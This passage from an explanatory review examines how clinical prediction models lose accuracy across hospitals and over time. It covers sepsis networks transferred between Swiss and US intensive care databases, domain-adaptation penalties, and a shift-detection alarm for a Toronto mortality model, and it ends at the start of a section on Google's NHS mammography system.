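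One was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For a given value x, let F₁(x) and F₂(x) be the shares of stays in the two databases with a value of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

A small p-value means that a gap this large would be unlikely if both sets of stays came from the same distribution. The researchers counted a measurement as shifted if p was below 0.01 for all four summaries, after correcting for the number of tests. By this standard, 18 of the 48 measurements differed between HiRID and MIMIC-IV, 19 between HiRID and eICU, and 29 between MIMIC-IV and eICU.

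The other comparison used Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. If patients in two units average 18 and 20 breaths a minute and the standard deviation is 4 in both, d is 0.5. Values from 0.5 to 0.8 count as medium, and higher values as large. MIMIC-IV and HiRID had medium or large differences in 18 measurements, and eICU and HiRID in 16, but MIMIC-IV and eICU, the two American databases, in only seven.

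The American pair appears the most different on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but the most alike on Cohen's d, probably because of sample size. The American databases are the two largest, and with that many stays, a gap of about 0.8 percentage points between the cumulative distributions is enough for p < 0.01. A hospital comparing its own data with a vendor's needs Cohen's d more than the p-value, because Cohen's d helps show whether a difference is big enough to matter, while with enough patients almost any difference is statistically significant.

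Some of the differences may not come from the patients. Band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others. Tranchellini and colleagues suspect that laboratories reported the test differently, but they did not change the values. A unit conversion might have removed that shift before the data reached any model.

The tests also do not measure how often staff ordered each measurement. The networks received this information because the researchers flagged missing measurements before filling each gap with the last known value. A doctor who orders a lactate test is often worried about sepsis, so the flag is informative, but it also depends on local ordering habits. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison of MIMIC-IV and eICU by Yamamoto and colleagues, who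 linked predictors of this kind to a larger shift between databases in models of death from sepsis.

### What the networks lost in transfer

Tranchellini and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on six-hour windows of these measurements: a convolutional network, which detects short patterns over time; InceptionTime, a deeper convolutional network; and an LSTM, which processes the hours in sequence and carries information forward. Windows counted as positive from six hours before the onset of sepsis until some hours after it, so recognising sepsis that had already begun also counted as a correct prediction.

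The table gives AUROCs for the convolutional network, which transferred slightly better than the others. The third column shows results for a network trained on one database and used unchanged on another. The last three columns show results for networks trained from scratch on part or all of the second database's training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Used unchanged | Trained locally on 5% | Trained locally on 20% | Trained locally on 100% |
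|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| eICU | HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| HiRID | MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| HiRID | eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.702 |

For all three network designs, an imported network scored 0.06 to 0.13 lower than one trained on all the local data. Its precision was also lower, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged windows that are truly positive over all thresholds. This average was then divided by the share that random flagging would achieve. On eICU, the resulting ratio was 1.6 for the convolutional network imported from HiRID and 2.1 for the local one.

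An imported network still beat a local one when local data were very scarce. The percentages don't show the number of stays, which at 5% of the training data is about 1,200 in HiRID and 5,000 in eICU. In three of the four rows, the local network matched the imported one at between 2,400 and 5,100 stays, or sooner. In the row from eICU to HiRID, the local network needed more than 4,800.

The smaller differences in the table are probably noise. The HiRID test set contains only 170 stays with sepsis, so an AUROC near 0.7 is uncertain by roughly 0.04 either way, and the researchers trained every network with the same random seed. They conclude that networks transfer to HiRID better from eICU than from MIMIC-IV, but the difference is 0.013 for the convolutional network, and the LSTM transferred better from MIMIC-IV.

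The study also did not test transfer between the two American databases, because the researchers could not rule out that some hospitals had contributed to both. Every result therefore comes from moving a network between Switzerland and the United States. The pair of databases most alike by Cohen's d is missing, so whether a smaller measured shift leads to a smaller loss remains untested.

### Five ways to use another hospital's data

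A hospital that wants a sepsis model may have access to a model already trained at another hospital, that hospital's patient records, or neither. Tranchellini and colleagues compared five strategies that suit different situations. They counted fine-tuning and retraining as variants of one strategy, though the two performed very differently.

| Strategy | Needed from the other hospital | Procedure |
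|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Trained network | Run it unchanged on local patients |
| Fine-tuning | Trained network | Freeze the early layers and adjust only the final ones on local patients |
| Retraining | Trained network | Start from its weights and adjust all of them on local patients, in small steps |
| Target training | Nothing | Start from random weights and train only on local patients |
| Supervised domain adaptation | Patient records | Train on labelled patients from both hospitals, with a penalty if the network represents the two groups differently |
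| Pooled training | Patient records | Merge both sets of records and train as if they came from one hospital |

The choice of method often depends on which data are available. A vendor can ship a network to any customer, but privacy rules may prevent it from sending the records used to train the network. Epic's second model avoids this problem at Mass General Brigham through target training, which uses the hospital system's own patient data with Epic's design and list of predictors.

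### The penalty in domain adaptation

Supervised domain adaptation needs more explanation. A neural network first turns a patient's measurements into a list of numbers called features, and its last part, the classifier, turns the features into a risk. If Bern's patients and Boston's patients produce features in different ranges, the classifier has to learn two rules at once, with few examples for one of them. The method adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, to push the two sets of features together:

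total loss = source loss + target loss + λ × alignment loss

The source is the hospital that has plenty of data, and the target is the hospital that will use the model. The first two terms measure prediction errors on labelled patients from the source and the target. λ sets the weight of the alignment loss. Tranchellini and colleagues tried two forms of this loss.

The first is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar patients are within each hospital with how similar they are across the two. Similarity between two feature lists a and b comes from a Gaussian kernel, k(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The researchers combined five such kernels with different widths σ. With n source patients s and m target patients t, the squared discrepancy is

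MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(sᵢ, tⱼ)

Suppose the network produces a single feature, which is 0 and 1 for two source patients and 2 and 3 for two target patients, and the similarity between two values is k(a,b) = exp(−(a − b)²). The average similarity is 0.684 within each hospital, counting each patient's similarity to itself, and 0.101 between hospitals, so MMD² is 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.101 = 1.17. If the target patients also had values 0 and 1, MMD² would be 0. A hospital can also calculate MMD² on its incoming data to warn of changes.

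The second form is correlation alignment, or CORAL. It compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With d features and covariance matrices C_S and C_T for the two hospitals, its usual form is

CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. In the small example, the CORAL loss is 0, because the values 0 and 1 vary exactly as much as 2 and 3. CORAL is blind to a constant offset between hospitals, such as one laboratory whose readings are all higher, and leaves the network's ordinary prediction losses to deal with it. MMD penalises the offset directly.

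Both penalties compare all the patients of one hospital with all the patients of the other, whether or not they have sepsis. If sepsis is more common in one hospital, its patients' features should differ on average, and the penalties work to reduce that real difference. The two prediction losses counter this effect because they use the sepsis labels. The effect was probably small here because the sepsis rates were close, between 4.6% and 6.3% of stays. It would be a greater concern at a hospital with three times the sepsis rate of the source hospital.

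The value of λ needs tuning, and the researchers settled on 1 or 10 for MMD and 1,000 or 10,000 for CORAL, depending on the network. The CORAL weights are probably so large because dividing by 4d² makes the loss tiny. The tuning matters for the comparison because pooled training had no equivalent setting to tune for best performance.

### Which strategy won, and at what size

Tranchellini and colleagues grouped their results by the number of local stays available for training and ranked the strategies by average score across the four transfers and three network designs.

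With fewer than 8,000 stays, retraining performed best, followed by pooled training. Both beat fine-tuning and direct use, by up to 14% in AUROC. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, the two forms of domain adaptation performed best. They improved AUROC by 3 to 8% over retraining and fine-tuning, and their results varied least from one transfer to the next. Above 32,000 stays, pooled training had the best AUROC and target training the best precision, but retraining performed best for the convolutional network considered alone.

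Every result in that last group, above 32,000 stays, comes from a network trained first on HiRID and then moved to a database at least twice as large. HiRID has only 24,055 training stays, so it never appears as a large target. It is unsurprising that the source data added little in these transfers. The study has no evidence about a hospital with 40,000 stays and access to a source of several hundred thousand.

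The evidence for the rankings for the convolutional network alone is also weak. Each comparison rests on four pairs of scores, one per transfer, and with so few pairs the Wilcoxon signed-rank test the researchers used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125. The rankings that combine all three designs are based on more pairs.

The researchers highlight fine-tuning's poor performance because most earlier studies relied on it. They did not test the cause, but their procedure suggests one. Fine-tuning changed only the final layers, so the early layers still converted measurements into features in the way that suited the first hospital. If the second hospital reports band neutrophils on another scale, or orders lactate for different reasons, the final layers receive features that misrepresent those measurements. Retraining starts from the same weights but can also correct the early layers.

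Many researchers would also call the retraining procedure fine-tuning, so the result is a warning about frozen layers more than about adapting a finished network. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) supports this reading. It fine-tuned a network pretrained on intensive care records, using 30% of the available data from other databases. The fine-tuned network beat networks trained from scratch on all of that data, except on eICU. In Tranchellini's table, eICU was also the only target where a network trained on 5% of the local data beat the imported one.

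Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, found a similar progression with statistical models and boosted trees. Using the outside model alone worked best with very little local data, and refitting it worked best with more. With plenty of local data, the outside data added nothing. Tranchellini's ranking did not show the first stage, since retraining beat direct use even in the smallest group. But the smallest training set there had about 1,200 stays, so using an imported model unchanged may be best only when a hospital has fewer stays than that.

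Methods designed to handle shift have been less successful in other studies. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites one study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across the hospitals of eICU, and another in which they failed across years in MIMIC. Those studies predicted death rather than sepsis, and in the sepsis study supervised domain adaptation had its largest advantage with an intermediate amount of data. The safest conclusion is that alignment sometimes helps, and a hospital has to check whether it does in its own case.

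Checking which procedure works best is hard when data are scarce. Five percent of HiRID's training data contains about 76 stays with sepsis, and a hospital with that little data would have to use some of those stays to choose between six procedures. *AutoAdapt* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing complete adaptation recipes and treating the reliability of the comparison as part of the task.

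The problem hardly arose in Tranchellini's experiments. The researchers shrank the training set in steps but do not describe shrinking the validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training. If it stayed whole, the smallest HiRID experiment trained on 1,200 local stays and used another 2,673, including 161 with sepsis, for validation. A real hospital with only 1,200 stays would probably do worse than the ranking suggests.

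The paper's practical advice is also more optimistic than its results. It suggests that a hospital could use domain adaptation with a few months of its own records, such as 1,000 cases. Retraining ranked first in that range, although domain adaptation reached some of the highest single scores there. A unit that admits 2,000 patients a year would need four years of records to reach the range where domain adaptation led on average.

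### Labels and probabilities

All of this evidence is retrospective. No one at the three sites saw the networks' output, so the study cannot show what happens when records arrive late or when doctors act on an alert.

The labels may also differ between databases. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 with the same code everywhere and required at least three days of continuous antibiotics as proof of infection. But the code can only find an infection that a doctor suspected, cultured and treated, and doctors in Bern and Boston may not do so at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that they measured shift only in the predictors and assumed that the outcome meant the same thing in every database. Changing the definition of sepsis moved Epic's AUROC by 0.09 on unchanged scores, so some of the loss between databases could come from labels. Training on local data would recover that part of the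 loss too, because the network would learn how sepsis is recorded locally, and the improvement would look like better prediction of the disease itself.

The study reports how well the networks rank patients but reports little on calibration, a gap that matters more than usual because of how the networks were trained. Sepsis windows are rare, so the researchers gave them extra weight in the loss, which raises predicted risks. If 5% of windows are positive and each counts 19 times as much as a negative one, a network that learns perfectly will predict a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 5%. Subtracting the logarithm of the weight, here 2.94, from the log-odds would correct this at the hospital where the network was trained. Another hospital would need a different constant if sepsis were more or less common there.

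Tranchellini and colleagues suggest that a network trained on merged records from two hospitals might overstate risk in one, causing too many alerts, and understate it in the other, causing too few. The pooled AUROC may not reveal this, and they did not test for it.

Calibration can also drift within a single hospital. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, then followed them through later years, including the Covid-19 pandemic. The AUROCs did not change significantly in any year. The calibration curves shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury. Net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones at a chosen threshold, stayed about the same. The corresponding author works for Dedalus, which sells clinical software. The sepsis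 labels came from diagnosis codes at discharge, the kind of label that Singh blamed for Epic's overstated results.

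## Monitoring a mortality model in seven Toronto hospitals

The German researchers found calibration shifts by reviewing completed years of records. A hospital that uses a model every day needs an earlier warning, preferably before it knows which patients got worse. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built an alarm for this purpose in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* and simulated its use on the records of 143,049 adults. The patients had stayed at least a day on the general internal medicine wards of five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto between January 2010 and August 2020.

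The model behind the alarm is an LSTM that estimates, once a day starting 24 hours after admission, the probability that the patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 predictors include laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data, which the researchers averaged over each day for up to six days. They trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on patients from 2019 and 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 for infections and 0.86 for circulatory diseases, but 0.77 for tumours and 0.75 for a group made up mainly of palliative care patients.

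The way the researchers filled in missing test results may make these figures look better than they should. They copied the last known value forward or, if there was none, the next value backward. The result of a test first ordered on day three would then also appear on day one. If they filled the gaps before making the daily predictions, the early predictions used results that a live system would not have had.

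### From 546 numbers to one

The alarm compares recent patients with a reference set drawn from the model's training data. Each patient has 91 predictors on each of six days, or 546 numbers, and a statistical test on that many numbers needs many more patients to detect the same difference than a test on a few. Subasri and colleagues therefore ran both sets through the mortality network and compared only the predicted risks.

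The idea comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They named it black box shift estimation because it needs a model's outputs but no knowledge of its inner workings. Their example is a pneumonia model built in August from X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% had pneumonia. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, and then in January it flags 5%. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons, the model's sensitivity and false positive rate have not changed, and the share of patients it flags depends only on the prevalence:

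share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose the model catches 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients, which fits the 0.1% it flagged at first. The equation then gives a January prevalence of (5 − 0.04) / (60 − 0.04), or 8.3%. The true rate is higher than the flagged share because the model misses 40% of cases. Lipton and colleagues proved that, as long as the disease looks the same, the distribution of the model's outputs changes if and only if the prevalence does. The proof also requires the model to flag patients with and without the disease at different rates.

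Subasri and colleagues used only the part of this method that compares outputs, and did not estimate a new prevalence. They also applied it to changes such as a new laboratory test, where the findings themselves change and the proof no longer holds. Their alarm therefore shows that the predicted risks have changed, but not why.

The practical case for testing outputs comes largely from experiments by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) in *Failing Loudly*. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs in many ways, such as by adding noise, rotating the images or removing pictures of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at p < 0.05. With 10 images from the altered set, a test on a classifier's outputs detected 19% of the changes, and a test on the raw pixels detected 3%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70% and 54%. At that sample size, the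 output test detected 96% of the large changes but only 40% of the small ones.

Those figures come from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, applied to each output separately. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the outputs with maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that the intensive care researchers used as a training penalty. This combination detected 50% of changes at 1,000 images, fewer than maximum mean discrepancy detected with any of the other five summaries they tested. Subasri and colleagues nevertheless chose this combination because it worked best on their own hospital records after they added artificial noise and swapped features. These artificial changes may not resemble the ones that occur in hospitals.

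### A test on eight patients

Suppose the model gave four reference patients risks of 2%, 5%, 6% and 12%, and four patients this week risks of 9%, 18%, 25% and 31%. The similarity function is the one from the sepsis example, exp(−(a − b)²), with risks in units of ten percentage points. The average similarity is 0.804 within the reference group, 0.503 within this week's group and 0.297 between the two groups. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is therefore 0.804 + 0.503 − 2 × 0.297 = 0.713.

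A permutation test checks whether a discrepancy of 0.713 is larger than chance would be likely to produce. It pools the eight risks, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way and recalculates the discrepancy each time. Three of the 35 divisions, including the real one, give 0.713 or more, so the p-value is 3/35, or 0.086. An alarm set at p < 0.05 would not go off, although this week's average risk is more than three times the reference average.

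If the patients at 9% and 12% swapped groups, the two groups would no longer overlap, and the real division would be the most extreme of the 35. The p-value would then be 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest possible with four patients in each group. An alarm set at 0.01 could never go off with so few patients. With many thousands, it would go off too easily, like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the two American intensive care databases.

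Subasri and colleagues fitted their detector on 10,000 random reference patients and tested it with growing numbers of recent patients. Using 1,000 recent encounters (hospital stays) worked best for triggering updates to the model.

### The 14-day window

To find out when a change happened, the researchers repeated the test every day from 1 March 2019 to 31 August 2020, each time using patients from the previous 14 days. They chose two weeks because the average hospital stay was slightly shorter than that, and because it balanced the number of patients against the speed of the response.

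A sudden change affects about 7% of a 14-day window after one day and half of it after a week. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues on samples of 1,000 images, the output test detected 54% of changes when a tenth of the images were altered, 72% when half were and 84% when all were. A hospital might therefore wait a week or more for an alarm after a sudden change.

The seven Toronto hospitals together contributed about 500 patients per fortnight on average, or about 70 each, so the test's 1,000 encounters presumably include some patients more than once. A single hospital would need a much longer window or would have to accept missing all but large shifts.

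### What set off the alarm

The researchers ran the detector on several changes they expected to affect the model. Troponin, BNP and D-dimer are blood tests used mainly to look for heart attacks, heart failure and blood clots, respectively.

| Reference patients and new patients | Alarm | Reported change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One sex and the other | No | |
| Different age groups | Yes below 65, more strongly in younger groups | |
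| Admissions from nursing homes or acute care centres | Yes | |
| Academic hospitals, then community hospitals | No | |
| Community hospitals, then academic hospitals | Yes | −0.05 at age 65 and over, +0.07 in younger patients |
| Before and after two hospitals upgraded their troponin test | No | |
| Before and after one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP and D-dimer | Yes | −0.12 for respiratory diseases, with falls in several other groups |
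| Before and during Covid-19, whole period | No | |
| Covid-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 | |

The two hospital comparisons involve the same two groups of patients, so a test on the raw records would find the same difference in both directions. The asymmetry probably arises because each comparison uses the outputs of a network trained on its own reference hospitals. The network trained on the community hospitals gave academic patients a different pattern of risks. In the study's 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, the researchers suggested that academic hospitals have kinds of patients that community hospitals rarely see. They found that accuracy fell most for patients with tumours, who were much more common at the academic hospitals.

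For patients under 65, the AUROC rose by 0.07 when the model moved from community to academic hospitals, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. This area depends heavily on the death rate, so a change in that rate could explain part of the fall.

Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the standard deviations of these gains were 0.02 to 0.04, so the difference between the two approaches may be noise. Adding more community data during fine-tuning made the model worse at academic hospitals. Compton and colleagues similarly found that adding a second hospital sometimes hurt their X-ray networks. Fine-tuning a model trained at the same type of hospital improved results everywhere except at one academic hospital, even though the researchers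 updated only the last layer, which had worked poorly in the sepsis study.

The alarm did not go off when two hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test in February 2015, even though the switch changed what a given reading means. If the network gives troponin little weight, the predicted risks barely moved and no alarm was needed. If the network relies on troponin for a small group of heart patients, their risks could have changed without shifting the overall distribution enough to trigger the alarm. The published article gives accuracy changes only for the shifts that the alarm detected, so it does not show which explanation is correct.

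For BNP and D-dimer, unlike troponin, the laboratory kept its method but doctors changed how often they ordered the tests. The patients may not have changed, but their records had more gaps for the researchers to fill. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a longitudinal study of clinical AI systems already in use, found that this kind of change was more closely linked to worsening calibration than changes in patients' age or in how common the outcome was. Missing inputs and delayed data often appeared before calibration worsened.

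Subasri and colleagues date these two changes inconsistently. They first place the change in BNP testing in 2015 and the change in D-dimer testing in 2018. They then describe monitoring from March 2015 to July 2016 to cover a fall in D-dimer tests, and from September 2017 to January 2019 to cover a fall in BNP tests. One account must have the tests swapped, so readers cannot tell which test declined first or check the losses attributed to each against the dates.

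The length of the time window affected whether the detector found a shift during Covid-19. It found none when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with the years before, but 14-day windows showed a shift during April 2020, in Ontario's first wave and first lockdown. By summer the wards had probably returned to something closer to their usual mix of patients, diluting the April shift in the pooled comparison.

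### Updating the model after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues compared three policies for updating the model. The first never updated it, which is what most hospitals do. The second updated it on a fixed schedule, at intervals of 7 to 60 days. The third updated it only when the daily test detected a shift, using either the most recent data or all the data so far. Updating after a detected shift gave better results than updating on a schedule.

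The best settings reported for the third policy are updating every 120 days, training on the previous 60 days of data, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 encounters per test. The first two numbers are hard to interpret because this policy updates after an alarm, not at a fixed interval, and the longest fixed interval tested was 60 days. In the preprint, the researchers describe one setting for how many days of data to train on and another for how old those data should be, since the newest patients' outcomes may not have reached the database yet. The values they tested included 120 days for the first setting and 60 days for the second. The published settings may therefore mean 120 days of data that end 60 days before the update.

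The difference would matter in a crisis. Under the published wording, an update triggered in mid-April 2020 would train on patients from mid-February onwards, including the start of the first wave. Under the other reading, the training data would end in mid-February, before the wave arrived, so the update would not adapt the model to Covid-19. Under either reading, updating the model requires outcome data, although triggering the alarm does not, and it takes at least two weeks to know whether a patient survived that long.

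Training for longer made the network worse, because it adapted too closely to the recent patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones. Training on every recent patient worked better than training only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had predicted would die. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) also warns about overfitting and lists less drastic options than refitting a model on new data alone. The mildest is recalibration, the kind of adjustment that corrected the prostate calculators.

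The comparison between policies probably overstates the alarm's advantage. The researchers tuned the alarm's window, data delay, p-value threshold, sample size and length of training, but tried only a handful of intervals for the fixed schedule. They do not describe a separate period for tuning. If they chose the settings on the same 18 months they used for the comparison, part of the advantage comes from fitting the policy to events that a hospital could not have known in advance.

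### A gain of 0.44

Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after an alarm improved AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic (standard deviation 0.02, p = 0.007). The 0.44 cannot be a plain difference in AUROC if the rest of the study is right.

An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.44 means the locked model scored at most 0.56. If the updated model scored 0.85, the locked one would have scored 0.41, which is worse than ranking patients at random. Yet the model trained on data up to 2018 scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups reported above, on patients from 2019 and 2020, a period that includes the same pandemic months. The detector also found no shift over the pandemic as a whole.

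The measure seems clear. The published figure shows the change in AUROC against a baseline model, averaged over the period, and the preprint defines that baseline as a model without updates. A gain of 0.044 would fit the other results much better, so the decimal point may be misplaced, but that is only a guess. The p-value can't settle the size of the gain because it comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. A tiny gain in every run would produce the same p-value as a huge one. The study supports the claim that updating improved the ranking of patients, but it doesn't establish by how much.

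### Whether a shift predicts a loss of accuracy

The alarm is based on the premise that accuracy is about to fall when the predicted risks shift. In the preprint, the researchers called a shift harmful whenever the test gave a p-value below 0.05, which defines harm by the alarm rather than by the shift's effect on predictions. They also reported an exception to the premise, in which the alarm went off for patients aged 45 to 64 but the AUROC for this group did not fall.

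Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested a similar premise in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, using MIMIC-IV, the Boston database from the sepsis study. Their data covered 239,246 adult admissions from 2008 to 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. They compared the distribution of 61 features across years, without using a prediction model, and drew a map that places years with similar patients close together. They then trained models on each year's patients to predict death in hospital, tested every model on all 12 years and drew a second map from the results. Finally, they divided each map into two clusters and checked whether the same years were grouped together on both maps.

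The two maps agreed closely. The patient data split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. The sensitivity of the random forests, which combine many decision trees, split into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019, so the two splits differed only in where they placed 2014. Fisher's exact test, which measures how unlikely such an overlap would be by chance, gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for nearly every accuracy measure. Models generally did best when they were trained and tested on years from the same side of the break.

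The break occurred because US hospitals changed their system for coding diagnoses and procedures in 2015, from ICD-9, with about 13,000 codes, to ICD-10, with about 68,000. Most of the models' predictors were groups of these codes. The researchers had matched the old groups to the new ones, but some codes still ended up in different groups. Hospitals also assign these codes at the end of a stay, so a model that uses them could not have been used to predict risk for patients still in hospital.

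The p-values overstate the evidence. Fisher's test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, and each map broke only once. If two series each broke once at a random point in the 12 years, the breaks would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. The dates are also uncertain, because MIMIC-IV hides the exact admission year and the researchers' estimates can be off by a year. They acknowledge that this may have sharpened the break, although their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups. The study shows that one very large change in record-keeping came with a loss of accuracy, but not that the smaller shifts a daily alarm detects also come with one.

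The same group has since released a software library, *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026). One module maps changes in the data without using a model, and another trains models on each period and measures how much accuracy they lose in the others. A hospital with recorded outcomes can use the second module to check whether a shift found by the first affects accuracy.

### Calibration drift

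A model can also become inaccurate while its predicted risks stay the same. Suppose a new treatment prevents a third of the deaths on a ward without changing what doctors measure before they give it. The network receives the same inputs and predicts the same risks, so a test on its outputs detects no change. The AUROC may also stay the same if the treatment reduces risk by the same proportion for high-risk and low-risk patients. But the O:E ratio falls from 1 to 0.67, and every patient's predicted risk is too high.

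Something similar happened in US veterans' hospitals. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), the kidney injury study that Guan and colleagues describe, found that the models' ranking of patients stayed stable while their calibration worsened. Davis's thesis from the same year, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same pattern in models of death within 30 days of admission, an outcome close to the Toronto one. Both sets of models increasingly overestimated risk as kidney injuries and deaths became less common.

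Random forests and neural networks drifted less than most regression models, although for mortality a regression that penalises large coefficients drifted about as little as a random forest. In the kidney injury models, the models' drift patterns diverged when the relation between predictors and outcome changed. Davis and colleagues concluded that hospitals should update models in response to periods of rapid drift, not only every year or two. This supports updating after an alarm, but they measured drift in how well predictions agreed with outcomes, which an alarm on predicted risks alone does not measure.

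Subasri and colleagues report no calibration results, so we cannot tell from their study whether the alarm would have caught this kind of failure. They also gave deaths extra weight during training, which raises the predicted risks, as in the sepsis networks. A doctor could use such a model to decide whom to see first, but would need a recalibrated version to tell a family the patient's chance of survival.

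Poor calibration matters whenever a fixed threshold triggers an action. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examines a model that the Veterans Health Administration runs nationwide. According to the summary in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), the share of flagged patients who went on to have the predicted event fell over time, and false positives increased. Clinicians therefore saw more unnecessary flags, whether or not the model's ranking of patients changed.

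Deaths within two weeks become known fairly quickly, so a hospital could also check calibration directly, but deaths are rare. If the Toronto wards had the same death rate as the MIMIC-IV admissions, the seven hospitals would record about 15 deaths every two weeks, and the O:E ratio would be uncertain by about 50% either way. Narrowing the uncertainty to 25% takes about 60 deaths, which the seven hospitals together would reach in about two months and a single hospital in just over a year. An alarm on the predicted risks is faster because every patient has a predicted risk and few of them die, but it doesn't check whether those risks match the observed deaths.

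### False alarms and harmless shifts

The Toronto simulation ran a test on each of 550 days. With a threshold of 0.01, chance alone would set off the alarm on five or six of those days, and with a threshold of 0.05 on about 27. Consecutive windows share 13 of their 14 days, so false alarms would tend to come in runs, which look more convincing than isolated ones. A false alarm also does more harm in this design than in most, because it starts an update, and each unnecessary update risks fitting the network too closely to a few weeks of patients.

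A laboratory that uses a neural network to look for traces of leukaemia after treatment handled this problem with a second rule. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (2025) describes the network's first six months in routine use. The monitoring software flagged 26 of 874 samples (3%) as unusual, but the laboratory counted a shift only if five or more samples from the same day deviated in the same direction, which never happened. Staff investigated the 26 cases and found sporadic outliers. The rule limits false alarms but has low sensitivity. The laboratory processed about seven samples per working day, so a fault that affected a third of them would involve fewer than five samples and the rule would miss it.

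A monitoring system can raise fewer false alarms in testing than it will on a ward. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for medical AI, includes a test of whether a detector could tell one hospital's patients from another's. The detector applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to 34 measurements. It raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital, and it detected the other hospital every time once batches had 500 patients or more. But the researchers drew the same-hospital batches at random from a single pool, so those batches did not vary the way real weeks do, for example because of influenza, holidays and new staff.

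Some alarms signal a real shift that doesn't affect the model's performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs of the same objects taken from the other. Their detector flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. They also found that in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as a standard test, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). This difference has no practical effect on a classifier.

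Ignoring alarms can also be risky. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that one hospital shut down its sepsis model during the pandemic after the number of alerts more than doubled. The study's own two hospitals had no such surge. The pandemic therefore seriously disrupted one model but had little effect on others, and a hospital could not have predicted from the date alone how its model would be affected.

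Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They train a second classifier to tell reference data from new data, then have an expert label only the new examples that it separates most clearly from the reference data. If the original model is often wrong on these examples, the shift is harmful. They could estimate the accuracy well by labelling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the full sample. The method suits X-rays, which a radiologist can reread the same afternoon. For the Toronto model, the label is whether the patient dies, so the hospital would have to wait two weeks for it.

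## Google's mammography system in NHS breast screening

Outcomes take even longer to appear in breast screening than on a hospital ward. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of both breasts, every three years. Two readers each examine the images and decide whether the woman needs further tests. Some services hold a panel review, known as arbitration, only when the readers disagree, while others hold one for every woman whom either reader wants to recall. A cancer missed at screening may go undetected until the woman finds a lump (an interval cancer) or has her next mammogram.

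Google built a neural network to replace the second reader. It analyses the four standard images, two of each breast, draws boxes around suspicious areas and scores each box. The highest score becomes the woman's score, and the network recommends recall if it is above the operating point. Google staff and NHS clinicians tested version 1.2 together, first on old mammograms and then in live clinics. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

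### Accuracy on older mammograms

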